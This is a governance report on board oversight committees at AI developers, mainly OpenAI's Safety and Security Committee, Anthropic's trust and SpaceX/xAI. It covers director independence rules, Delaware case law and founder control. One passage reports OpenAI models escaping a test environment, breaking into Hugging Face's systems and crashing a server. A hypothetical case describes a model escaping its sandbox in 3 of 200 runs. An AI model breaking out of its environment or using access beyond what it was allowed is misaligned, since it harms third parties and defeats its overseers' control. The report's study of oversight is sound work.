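# Independence and information access of board oversight committees at AI developers

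## What are these committees asked to judge?

A board of directors has final authority over a company. It chooses the chief executive, whom it can also dismiss, and approves the largest decisions, but it does not run the business day to day. Most directors have other jobs, and much of what they know about the company comes from the executives they supervise. An oversight committee is a smaller group of directors assigned by the board to study a subject more closely than the full board would.

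At companies that build advanced AI, one subject these committees judge is safety. A new model might help a criminal break into computer networks, or slip out of its developer's control. Somebody has to decide whether the danger is small enough for the company to go ahead. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, involves a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in that decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety and risk committee on its board. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) outside the board, whose trustees elect most of the directors.

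Directors on these committees have to judge whether a model or a working practice is safe enough. They also have to judge whether they can rely on the executives who say it is, because those executives often stand to gain when the company moves fast.

### How a board divides its work

Listed companies in the United States usually have three standing committees. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. The compensation committee sets executives' pay. The nominating committee proposes new directors, so it has a large say in who will supervise the executives. Nasdaq ordinarily requires a majority of the board and all members of the compensation and nominating committees to be independent, meaning that they have no tie to the company or its executives that would compromise their judgement.

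Controlled companies, in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors, are exempt from some committee independence rules. In a letter to SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large shareholders, objected to the company's plan to use the exemption (CII, 2026). SpaceX needs only an audit committee of independent directors, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026). Anthropic also counts as a controlled company, because of the trust's power over its board. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the nominating committee.

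None of these requirements concerns safety, so a developer that wants a safety committee has to design one. It may also have bodies with similar names but different standing. A management safety group consists of employees and reports to executives. OpenAI has one, the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) described as a cross-functional body that evaluates risks and makes recommendations to leadership. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the SSC can intervene. An advisory council consists of outsiders whom the company consults, and executives are free to ignore their advice.

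A board committee can have more force than either, because its authority comes from people who can overrule the chief executive, but being called a board committee does not guarantee that force. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC, the committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. At Anthropic, it is still unclear who makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

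### Three legal forms

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the business that develops and sells the models. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders to pay profits to, and its directors owe their duties to a stated mission. The Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, but OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that special voting rights let it appoint every director of the Group and replace them at any time. In October 2025, California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to oppose this arrangement, on conditions that the two sides recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation is a real check only if its directors think differently from the Group's, and most of them, including Altman, sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker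 that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. PBC status gives legal cover to a director who votes for a costly delay. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurts shareholders in the near term. But directors still decide how to balance these interests, and the duty leaves them a lot of discretion. OpenAI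 accepted a stricter rule for safety and security decisions. Under the 2025 memorandum, directors may consider only the mission in these decisions, not the stockholders' financial interest.

In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others or for a purpose. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic added the trust because it wanted more than the basic PBC form, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust has room for five trustees, who hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) said when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in July 2026. The trust is not a committee of the board and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive; it influences the company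 through the directors it elects. It also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, a role closer to that of an advisory council.

### Who oversees safety at board level

| Company | Body | Who appoints it | Is its charter public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | No, as of September 2026 |
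| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Anthropic's board, most of whose members the LTBT elects | Not confirmed |
| Google | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | No safety committee found | Elon Musk's votes elect the board | None found |

"Not checked" leaves open whether the boards of Google, Meta and Microsoft have such a committee.

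The authority of OpenAI's SSC comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The 2025 memorandum quotes a line that puts the committee in charge of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and its affiliates. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, was still asking the company in September 2026 to release the resolution itself. Outsiders therefore know the committee's main powers but cannot check their limits. For instance, OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter.

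The two known members of Anthropic's committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed him.

For SpaceX, Business Reporter listed the expected chairs of an audit committee and a combined compensation and nominating committee, and named no safety committee. The directors may handle safety in one of those committees or as a full board. In either case, Musk chooses the directors. He elects a majority through one class of stock and the rest through his share of the combined vote, according to SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*.

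### The model and the people who vouch for it

An invented case shows how the two judgements can conflict. A listed AI developer has a model ready for release in March. Its chief executive owns shares worth $10 billion. The finance staff expect a two-month delay to lower the share price by 3%, which would cost the chief executive $300 million on paper. Several other executives would miss a revenue target that their bonuses depend on. In testing, the model got out of its test environment in 3 of 200 runs, and the head of the safety team wants two months to find out why.

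The chief executive's staff write the briefing for the board's safety committee. They rate the overall risk as low, describe a fix, mention the three runs in an appendix, and leave out the request for more time. Three directors with other jobs receive the forty-page briefing on a Friday and vote the following Monday.

Nobody in this case has lied, and the staff may sincerely think the fix works. The committee still has to decide whether three escapes in 200 runs are tolerable, which it can do only if somebody reads the appendix. It also has to decide how much weight to give a recommendation from people who lose money if the committee says no.

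That weight can be put in numbers. Suppose the directors begin 80% confident that the model is safe, and suppose these executives would recommend release for 95 of every 100 safe models and for 80 of every 100 unsafe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the directors' confidence after they hear the recommendation:

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

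The recommendation has moved the directors' estimate by three percentage points. If the executives were more cautious and recommended release for only 20 of every 100 unsafe models, the last term would become 0.20 × 0.20 and the result would be 0.95. The two sets of executives could hand over the same forty pages, and the directors' estimate would rise by three points in one case and fifteen in the other. The difference comes from how the executives behave when a model is unsafe, which the directors cannot learn from the briefing. A committee that looks only at the technical evidence is therefore still assuming something about how the executives behave.

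The $10 billion stake is modest by the industry's standards. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A 3% fall in the share price would cost each of them at least $600 million. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

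A large stake can give an owner reason for care as well as haste, because an accident that ruined the company would ruin its founders' fortunes too. But the owner bears only part of the harm that a dangerous model does to other people, while shareholders bear the cost of a delay, which is quick and visible. Whether a particular executive's holdings encourage caution or speed depends on how the pay and shares are structured, and a committee that does not know those details can only guess which they encourage.

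The committee has to judge not only releases but also whether ongoing practices are safe enough to continue. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the weeks before. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Each of these was a decision that a practice was safe enough to continue. It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about any of them at the time.

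Directors and executives can also agree on every fact but still differ over how much risk is acceptable. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, described the committee's role as overseeing risk management at OpenAI. He also wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

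Boards sometimes have to judge people even when no model is in dispute. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. An independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

### Four conditions

The committee in the invented case could do its job only if four conditions held. The evidence about real committees should be read with the same conditions in mind.

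Committee members are independent if they do not owe their seats or income to the executives whose claims they assess, and are not friends with those executives. Stock exchanges and courts have formal tests for independence, which detect some ties better than others.

Members have the information they need if they learn about the three runs and the safety head's request early enough to act, preferably from someone with no stake in the release. The 2025 memorandum entitles the SSC's chair to attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and to receive whatever that board regularly receives, plus any additional safety material it gets. This is a strong right by ordinary standards, but its value still depends on what executives tell the board.

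Knowledge of incentives means that the members know about the $300 million, the bonuses, and any outside investment that would gain or lose value with the decision. The committee that needs this knowledge does not always have it. At OpenAI, a compensation committee of OpenAI Group oversees executive pay, while the SSC is a committee of the Foundation. The SSC's chair may sit in on the compensation committee's meetings, but the other SSC members have no such right under the memorandum.

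Power to act means that the members can stop the release and that somebody can remove an executive who misleads them. The SSC can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, but only other bodies can dismiss the chief executive. At SpaceX, only the holders of Class B shares can remove Musk, and he controls those votes, so he cannot be removed unless he votes for it (Fortune, 2026). A committee may also leave a power unused when using it would be expensive, which is why Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would survive a missed revenue target.

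## Who counts as an independent director?

The board usually decides whether a director is independent, using the rules of the stock exchange where the company lists its shares. Courts consider the question only when a shareholder sues. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's judges have done the most to work out which personal ties are too close. Exchange rules deal with a director's general position at the company, while a Delaware court considers whether the director could fairly judge a particular deal or accusation. Some directors who satisfied the exchange's rules have failed the court's test.

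### The exchanges' rules

Under the rules of the New York Stock Exchange, as NYSE (2026) sets them out, a director counts as independent only if the board determines that he or she has no "material relationship" with the company. Nasdaq, where SpaceX lists its shares, likewise leaves it to the board to decide whether a relationship would interfere with a director's judgement. Both exchanges then name some ties that rule a director out whatever the board thinks. These are the main ones:

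| Tie | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Employee of the company, or close relative of an executive officer, within the last three years | Same |
| Personal pay | More than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the last three years, not counting directors' fees | Same |
| Business dealings | Works for a firm whose payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years | Is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive of a firm whose payments to or from the company exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, in this year or any of the last three |
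| Shared pay committees | Executive, within the last three years, of another firm whose pay committee included one of the company's executives | Same |

The two formulas for business dealings can give different results for small firms. Suppose a director runs a consultancy that earns $900,000 of its $1.5 million revenue from the listed company. The director passes the NYSE's numerical test, because the payments are below $1 million, but fails Nasdaq's, because they are above $200,000. For very large firms, both limits are high. An executive of a cloud-computing company with revenue of $300 billion could join the board of an AI developer that pays the cloud company $5 billion a year. Neither limit would disqualify the executive, since 2% of $300 billion is $6 billion and 5% is $15 billion. The developer's board would still have to decide whether its fellow director's relationship was material.

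Directors' fees do not count towards the $120,000, however large they are. The NYSE explains in its commentary that even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, because its concern is independence from management. That makes sense if the aim is to protect shareholders from managers, since a director with a lot of stock has a reason to watch the managers closely. But a safety committee also has to protect people who own no shares. If a delayed release cut the share price by 3%, a director with $20 million of stock would lose $600,000, yet could still sit on the committee as an independent member.

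Neither exchange lists friendship as a disqualifying tie. The NYSE's commentary lists business, charitable and family relationships, "among others", as ties that may be material, so a board may consider a friendship but can also ignore it. Nasdaq applies its payment limit to a company's gifts to a director's charity. The NYSE does not treat these gifts as business payments, but it requires the company to disclose large ones if an independent director is an executive of the charity.

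A federal rule sets a stricter test for audit committee members on both exchanges. They may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company on top of their pay as directors, and they may not be affiliates of the company. A director who is not an executive and owns 10% of the shares or less does not count as an affiliate. For the pay committee, the board must consider where each member's income comes from and whether any affiliation puts the member under management's control. The pay committee can hire its own consultants and lawyers at the company's expense. Before choosing them, it must consider six possible signs of dependence, such as how much of an adviser's revenue comes from the company, but it may still hire an adviser who shows all six.

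The NYSE also makes companies publish the charters of their audit, pay and nominating committees. None of these rules apply to safety committees, so a company could put executives on one and keep its charter private without breaking them.

### How Delaware courts examine a director's ties

Most of the Delaware cases began as derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues executives or directors on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, so its board would normally decide whether to pursue it. The court therefore has to determine whether enough directors could decide impartially.

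In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares on inside information. Oracle gave the investigation to a committee of two new directors, both Stanford professors, who recommended ending the case. Neither depended on the accused for money. But one of the accused was himself a Stanford professor who had taught one of the committee members, another was a Stanford graduate and major donor, and Ellison had given the university millions and was considering giving more. Leo Strine, then a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled that the committee had failed to prove its independence. Without accusing the professors of bad faith, he reasoned that people are influenced by more than money, and that anybody would find it hard to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of their university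 of something so serious.

*Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) concerned share sales at Zynga, an online games company whose founder, Mark Pincus, controlled most of the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of three directors. One co-owned a private plane with Pincus, which the majority took as a sign of an unusually close friendship. The other two were partners at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that had invested in both Zynga and a company co-founded by Pincus's wife. Zynga's board had not classed these two as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court gave that a lot of weight.

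The third case involves Blue Bell Creameries, a small-town ice-cream maker whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak in 2015. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is best known for its holding on directors' duty of oversight, but the Delaware Supreme Court also considered whether one director, W. J. Rankin, could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Rankin had started at Blue Bell as an assistant to Kruse's father and retired as chief financial officer. The Kruse family had led a fundraising campaign that put his name on a building at a local college. The lower court had considered him independent, partly because he had once voted against Kruse on whether to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that deciding to sue a friend is much harder than voting against him on a question of governance.

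Blue Bell was a private company, so stock exchange independence rules didn't apply to it. If it had been listed, the rule against counting former employees as independent would have stopped applying to Rankin three years after he retired, even though he would presumably still have felt grateful to the family.

Delaware's judges do not treat every friendship this way. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a suit involving Martha Stewart's media company, the directors moved in the same social circles as Stewart, who held about 94% of the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court held that neither the friendships nor her votes were enough to cast doubt on their independence. The burden of proof also depends on the stage of the case. In *Sandys* and *Marchand*, the shareholders only had to raise a reasonable doubt because the cases had barely begun, whereas in *Oracle* the committee had to prove its own independence.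 Neither kind of ruling establishes whether the director would have been biased.

Judging independence case by case is attractive for safety committees because it can take account of a director's mentors, donors and friends. But it requires a lawsuit, usually one about money. If releasing a risky model raises the share price, an executive who owns shares gains in the same proportion as every other shareholder, and Delaware law does not generally treat a benefit that all shareholders receive equally as a conflict of interest.

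### Senate Bill 21

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature gave the exchange rules much more weight in court by passing Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which amended the state's corporate law on conflicts of interest. If the board of a listed company has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. A director's nomination by an interested person does not by itself defeat the presumption. When the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board must apply the exchange's rules as if the controller were the company, so payments from the controller count as well.

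SB 21 also made it easier for controllers to do business with their own companies. Ordinarily, when a controller is on both sides of a deal, a court can demand proof that the process and the price were fair. Delaware's Supreme Court had held in *In re Match Group* (2024) that to avoid this review, a controller needed approval from both a committee made up entirely of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* explains that under SB 21 either approval is enough unless the deal takes the company private. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies that the committee should be informed as well as disinterested.

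SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controller. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect a majority of the board now counts as a controller only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's.

Supporters saw the law as a correction to decisions such as *Match*, which had extended fairness review. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes it as an effort to restore predictability. Before the law, directors deciding whether to join a special committee, and companies planning deals, could not easily tell which friendships a judge would object to. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects the law with Delaware's fear of "DExit", the departure of companies to states whose law is more favorable to founders.

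Opponents argued that the law was contrary to Delaware's legal tradition and unconstitutional. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, academic commentators asked whether the legislature could limit the Court of Chancery's equitable powers (its powers to do what is fair where fixed rules fall short) in this way. A practical objection is that the presumption begins with the board's determination about its own members, and the shareholder has to rebut it before getting access to most of the evidence. SB 21 limited shareholders' right to inspect company records mainly to formal documents, such as minutes, board papers and the questionnaires in which directors report their own ties, but close relationships tend to come to light in emails and text messages.

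On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 as constitutional. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the new protections do not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that had arisen before the law passed. Later cases will have to decide how much evidence it takes to overcome the presumption.

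### When a founder controls the votes

Under the NYSE's rules, a controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its board, or independent nominating and pay committees. Nasdaq grants similar exemptions. The audit committee must still be independent, and the company has to disclose that it is using the exemptions. If it stops being a controlled company, the NYSE gives it a year to make its board and committees fully compliant.

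Founders rarely need to own most of a company to control it. The usual method is to give the founder's shares ten votes each and the public's shares one. If a founder holds all the ten-vote shares and nobody else has any, the founder has a majority once those shares make up more than one eleventh of the total, or about 9.1%. (With 100 shares in all, 10 ten-vote shares give the founder 100 votes against 90.)

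A director risks more by opposing a controlling founder than by opposing the chief executive of an ordinary company. At an ordinary company, the director risks an unpleasant meeting and perhaps the loss of the board's support at the next election, but the shareholders decide the result. At a founder-controlled company, the founder whom the director opposed casts the deciding votes. Directors know when they join the board that the founder can usually replace them at the next annual election without giving a reason.

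A director who depends on the founder's goodwill can pass every formal test of independence, because the stock exchanges look mainly at ties to the company. That goodwill may be worth more than anything the company pays. It might lead to an early investment in the founder's next business, a seat on another of the founder's boards, or introductions that advance a venture capitalist's career. A director without such prospects may also depend on the founder if the board fees are a large share of his or her income. Directors who depend on the founder may still vote well, and some are rich or stubborn enough not to care about losing the founder's goodwill. But outsiders cannot identify those directors from the board's classification alone.

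### *Tornetta v. Musk*

The trial over Musk's 2018 pay plan at Tesla revealed a lot about directors whom the company described as independent. The plan had twelve parts, each giving Musk options on 1% of Tesla's shares when the company reached both a market-value target and a revenue or profit target. The market-value targets ran from $100 billion to $650 billion. Musk and his brother Kimbal recused themselves from the board meeting that approved the plan. A third director, Steve Jurvetson, was on leave, and the other six voted in favour. Shareholders other than the Musks cast 73% of their votes for the plan.

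Richard Tornetta, a Tesla shareholder, sued even though this appeared to be good governance. Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, ruled for him in January 2024 after a five-day trial.

McCormick had to decide whether Musk controlled Tesla with only 21.9% of the votes. She found that he had at least controlled the transaction that set his pay. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) summarises her reasons. Musk sped the process up and slowed it down as he liked. Nobody could produce evidence of adversarial bargaining over the size of the award. The board did not compare the award with pay at similar companies. The defendants argued that no similar companies existed, but McCormick answered that such an extraordinary award made a comparison more important.

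Her 2024 opinion also examined the directors' personal ties. Antonio Gracias, whom Tesla had presented as its lead independent director, was a close friend of Musk's, had been on holiday with Musk's family, and had made a fortune by investing in his companies. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known Musk for years and had invested in his other businesses. James Murdoch was a friend who had also been on holiday with Musk. Robyn Denholm had no comparable friendship with him, but most of her wealth came from what Tesla paid her as a director, which she called life-changing. Much of the communication between Musk and the committee went through Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, who had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

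Each of these ties falls into a gap in the exchange rules. Friendship is not on the list of disqualifying ties, directors' fees do not count towards the $120,000 limit, and profits from a founder's other companies are not payments from the listed company.

McCormick found that Musk had controlled the deal, so the defendants had to prove that it was fair. They could not shift that burden because, in her view, no well-functioning committee of independent directors had approved the plan, and the shareholders had voted without knowing about the directors' conflicts. The defendants failed to prove fairness, and she cancelled the entire award.

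A few months later, Tesla's board set up a committee of two directors to consider moving the company's legal home to Texas. The committee later also considered whether to put the pay plan to a new vote. Joe Gebbia stepped down from it over possible doubts about his independence, so Kathleen Wilson-Thompson finished the work alone. Tesla sent shareholders the full text of McCormick's opinion, and holders of a majority of the disinterested shares again voted for the award. McCormick held that a vote after trial could not reverse her judgment.

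On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options. The judges reasoned that a court can cancel a contract only if it can return both sides roughly to where they started, and that nobody could give Musk back six years of work. The shares he already owned did not count as payment for that work, because Tesla had not promised them in exchange for it. The judges also held that McCormick should not have faulted the defendants for failing to propose a smaller award, since the plaintiff had the burden of justifying the remedy. They left Tornetta with nominal damages, which Bell, Kristy and Grasso put at $1 in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*.

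On appeal, the judges wrote that they had "varying views on the liability determination" and decided the case on the remedy alone. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* notes that the court did not address McCormick's rulings on liability. Her findings about the directors' ties therefore stand, but the higher court did not endorse them.

Other shareholders will find it harder to repeat Tornetta's argument, because Musk's 21.9% of the votes would fall well short of the one-third that SB 21 now requires. The Supreme Court also made such cases less lucrative by replacing the $345 million McCormick had awarded the plaintiff's lawyers with payment for their time, multiplied by four, plus expenses. Much of what the public knows about these directors comes from questioning under oath by lawyers who expected to be paid only if they won.

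McCormick found no sign that the six directors had tried to bargain with Musk. The directors do have a reasonable defence. Tesla's shareholders did extremely well, Musk would have received nothing from the plan if the company had stagnated, and investors approved the award even after reading the judge's criticism of it. But a good outcome for shareholders doesn't show whether the directors could have refused Musk.

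### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes in 2025 while owning roughly 13% of the shares, so Meta counts as a controlled company. It still has a committee for pay and nominations made up of directors classed as independent. An episode from 2016 gives some reason for caution about that label. The company, then called Facebook, wanted to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock without losing control. It formed a special committee of three directors to negotiate with him, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom the board regarded as independent. Court filings later showed that Andreessen had been texting Zuckerberg advice on how to argue his side, sometimes while the committee was questioning him. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a trial.

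Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2025, but neither had a majority alone. A director who opposed one founder could survive with the support of the other, so Alphabet's directors should have a little more freedom to disagree than Meta's. Alphabet's board classes most of its directors as independent, including John Doerr, the Kleiner Perkins investor whose independence the Delaware Supreme Court doubted in the Zynga case. He joined Google's board in 1999, when his firm was one of its first big backers, and he has served on Alphabet's pay committee. Zynga's board applied the same Nasdaq rules and classed him as not independent, but it was judging his connection with Pincus. His connection with Page and Brin is different, and no court has ruled on it.

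Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than that of any of these founders. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks handling the sale bought all the extra shares on offer. An earlier version of the filing put his share before the sale of new shares at 85.1%. Fortune reported on a letter from overseers of investment funds that put his share of the equity at 42%.

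The percentage understates his power over the board. He keeps his right to elect a majority of the directors for as long as he holds most of the votes of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reports that he held 93.6% of Class B and can also remove the Class B directors and fill their vacant seats. The other holders' Class B shares come to roughly 2.5% of all the company's shares. If they kept theirs, Musk could sell until his own Class B holding was only slightly larger than that, and he would still choose most of the board. (At Anthropic, the trust holds the comparable class.)

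Musk chairs SpaceX's nine-member board, according to RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* names Gracias, Ehrenpreis and Jurvetson among the directors, all of whom were on Tesla's board in 2018. Gracias and Ehrenpreis voted for the pay plan, and McCormick found both of them too close to Musk. Jurvetson did not vote on it, and the court dismissed the claims against him. Bret Johnsen, another director, is also SpaceX's chief financial officer and reports to Musk in that role. Donald Harrison, also a director, is an executive at Google, which is so large that Nasdaq's payment limit is very hard to reach, since 5% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue was about $17.5 billion.

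The exemptions allow SpaceX to put any of these people on its pay and nominating committee. Shareholders who want to challenge a director's independence will also have to do so under Texas law, because SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders who bring derivative suits, and few investors could reach 3% in a company of this size. Directors' independence matters here because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, when Musk controlled both companies.

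### Is founder control good for oversight?

Google's founders made the standard case for founder control in the letter that accompanied their 2004 share sale. They argued that outside investors press companies for smooth quarterly results, while founders protected from takeovers can make investments that take many years to pay off. The same argument applies to safety. In the hypothetical two-month delay, a chief executive who answers to impatient shareholders may fear losing his job if the share price drops, but a founder with 61% of the votes can accept the loss and wait. If that founder cares about safety, nobody can force the company to hurry, and the safety team needs to persuade only one person.

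But a founder with that much control can replace directors who object to releasing a model early, so a safety committee can hold out only for as long as he lets it. This is a problem even with a careful founder, who may change his mind or leave the company to heirs. It would be a smaller problem if founder control expired. CII has told SpaceX that unequal voting tends to entrench managers and reduce a company's long-term value, and that CII's members find perpetual arrangements the most problematic. SpaceX's Class B shares lose their extra votes only when their owner transfers them. A growing proportion of companies with two classes of stock have instead adopted a time limit, after which every share has one vote unless the holders of each class agree to an extension.

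Some evidence suggests that the benefits fade. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American companies with two classes of stock tended to list at higher valuations than similar companies with one class, but that the difference disappeared within about six to nine years. They measured share prices, so the finding supports CII's argument about value but has little bearing on whether founders manage danger well. A time limit would make directors less dependent on the founder, but it would also give more power to the investors most likely to complain about a delayed release.

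## How do boards at ordinary companies come to side with the chief executive?

At most listed companies no founder controls the votes, so the directors can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. They seldom do, and researchers have studied for decades how often the reason is board capture, in which directors defer to the executives they are supposed to check. Most of the research is on American listed companies, because they have to publish their directors' names and their executives' pay. Researchers usually judge a board by whether it dismisses a chief executive after bad results, how much it pays the chief executive, and whether that pay depends on performance.

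### Bargaining over board seats

A board can become less independent even if none of its directors is weak or dishonest. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, built a mathematical model in which the chief executive and the existing directors bargain over who will fill vacancies on the board. Everyone estimates the chief executive's ability from the company's results. The directors can look more closely, which takes effort, and they dismiss the chief executive if they conclude that a replacement would do better. In this model, directors are more independent the less they dislike the work of monitoring, whereas stock exchanges define independence by a director's ties.

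Suppose a company expects to earn $130 million a year under its current chief executive and $100 million under the best available replacement. Losing him would cost $30 million a year, so he can bargain with the board for concessions worth up to that much. He may take some of them as pay and the rest as new directors who will ask fewer questions. If two bad years lower the estimate of earnings under him to $100 million, he has nothing left to bargain with, and the directors can fill the next board vacancy with someone stricter.

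A chief executive's success also makes monitoring him seem less worthwhile. Suppose the worst discovery the directors could make would lower their estimate of his value to the company by $20 million. If they now estimate it at $130 million, he would still be better than the replacement after that discovery, so there is little point in investigating him. If they now estimate it at $110 million, the same discovery would lead them to replace him. This reasoning makes sense as long as the directors care only about earnings. A safety committee would be mistaken to adopt it, because a chief executive can be very good at making money and careless about danger.

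A model can't establish how often any of this happens, but it explains why simple comparisons between companies can mislead. If successful chief executives win friendlier boards, friendly boards will tend to appear at successful companies whether or not the boards contributed to the success.

### Choosing the new directors

In the 1990s many chief executives openly helped choose the directors who would supervise them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, compared American companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or where no such committee existed, with companies where independent directors made the nominations. Companies in the first group appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest such as business dealings with the company. When they appointed an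 independent director, their share price reacted less favourably than at companies in the second group. Investors apparently doubted that a director the chief executive had helped choose would be much of a check on him.

Shivdasani and Yermack's data cover only 1994 to 1996, and the comparison cannot separate cause from effect. A powerful chief executive might get both a seat on the nominating committee and a friendly board, in which case removing him from the committee would change little.

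The practice has since almost disappeared at large companies. The stock exchanges began to require independent nominating committees after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Using the same definition, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, found that chief executives were involved in nominations at about 54% of the companies in their sample in 1998 and 1.9% in 2010. They argue that chief executives have kept some influence, since at the very least they approve the list of candidates, whom shareholders nearly always elect. Anthropic, as a controlled company, has returned to something close to the older arrangement by putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

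### Co-opted directors

Coles and colleagues wanted a measure of capture that would work even after chief executives had left the nominating committees. They called a director co-opted if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office, and defined:

Co-option = number of co-opted directors / board size

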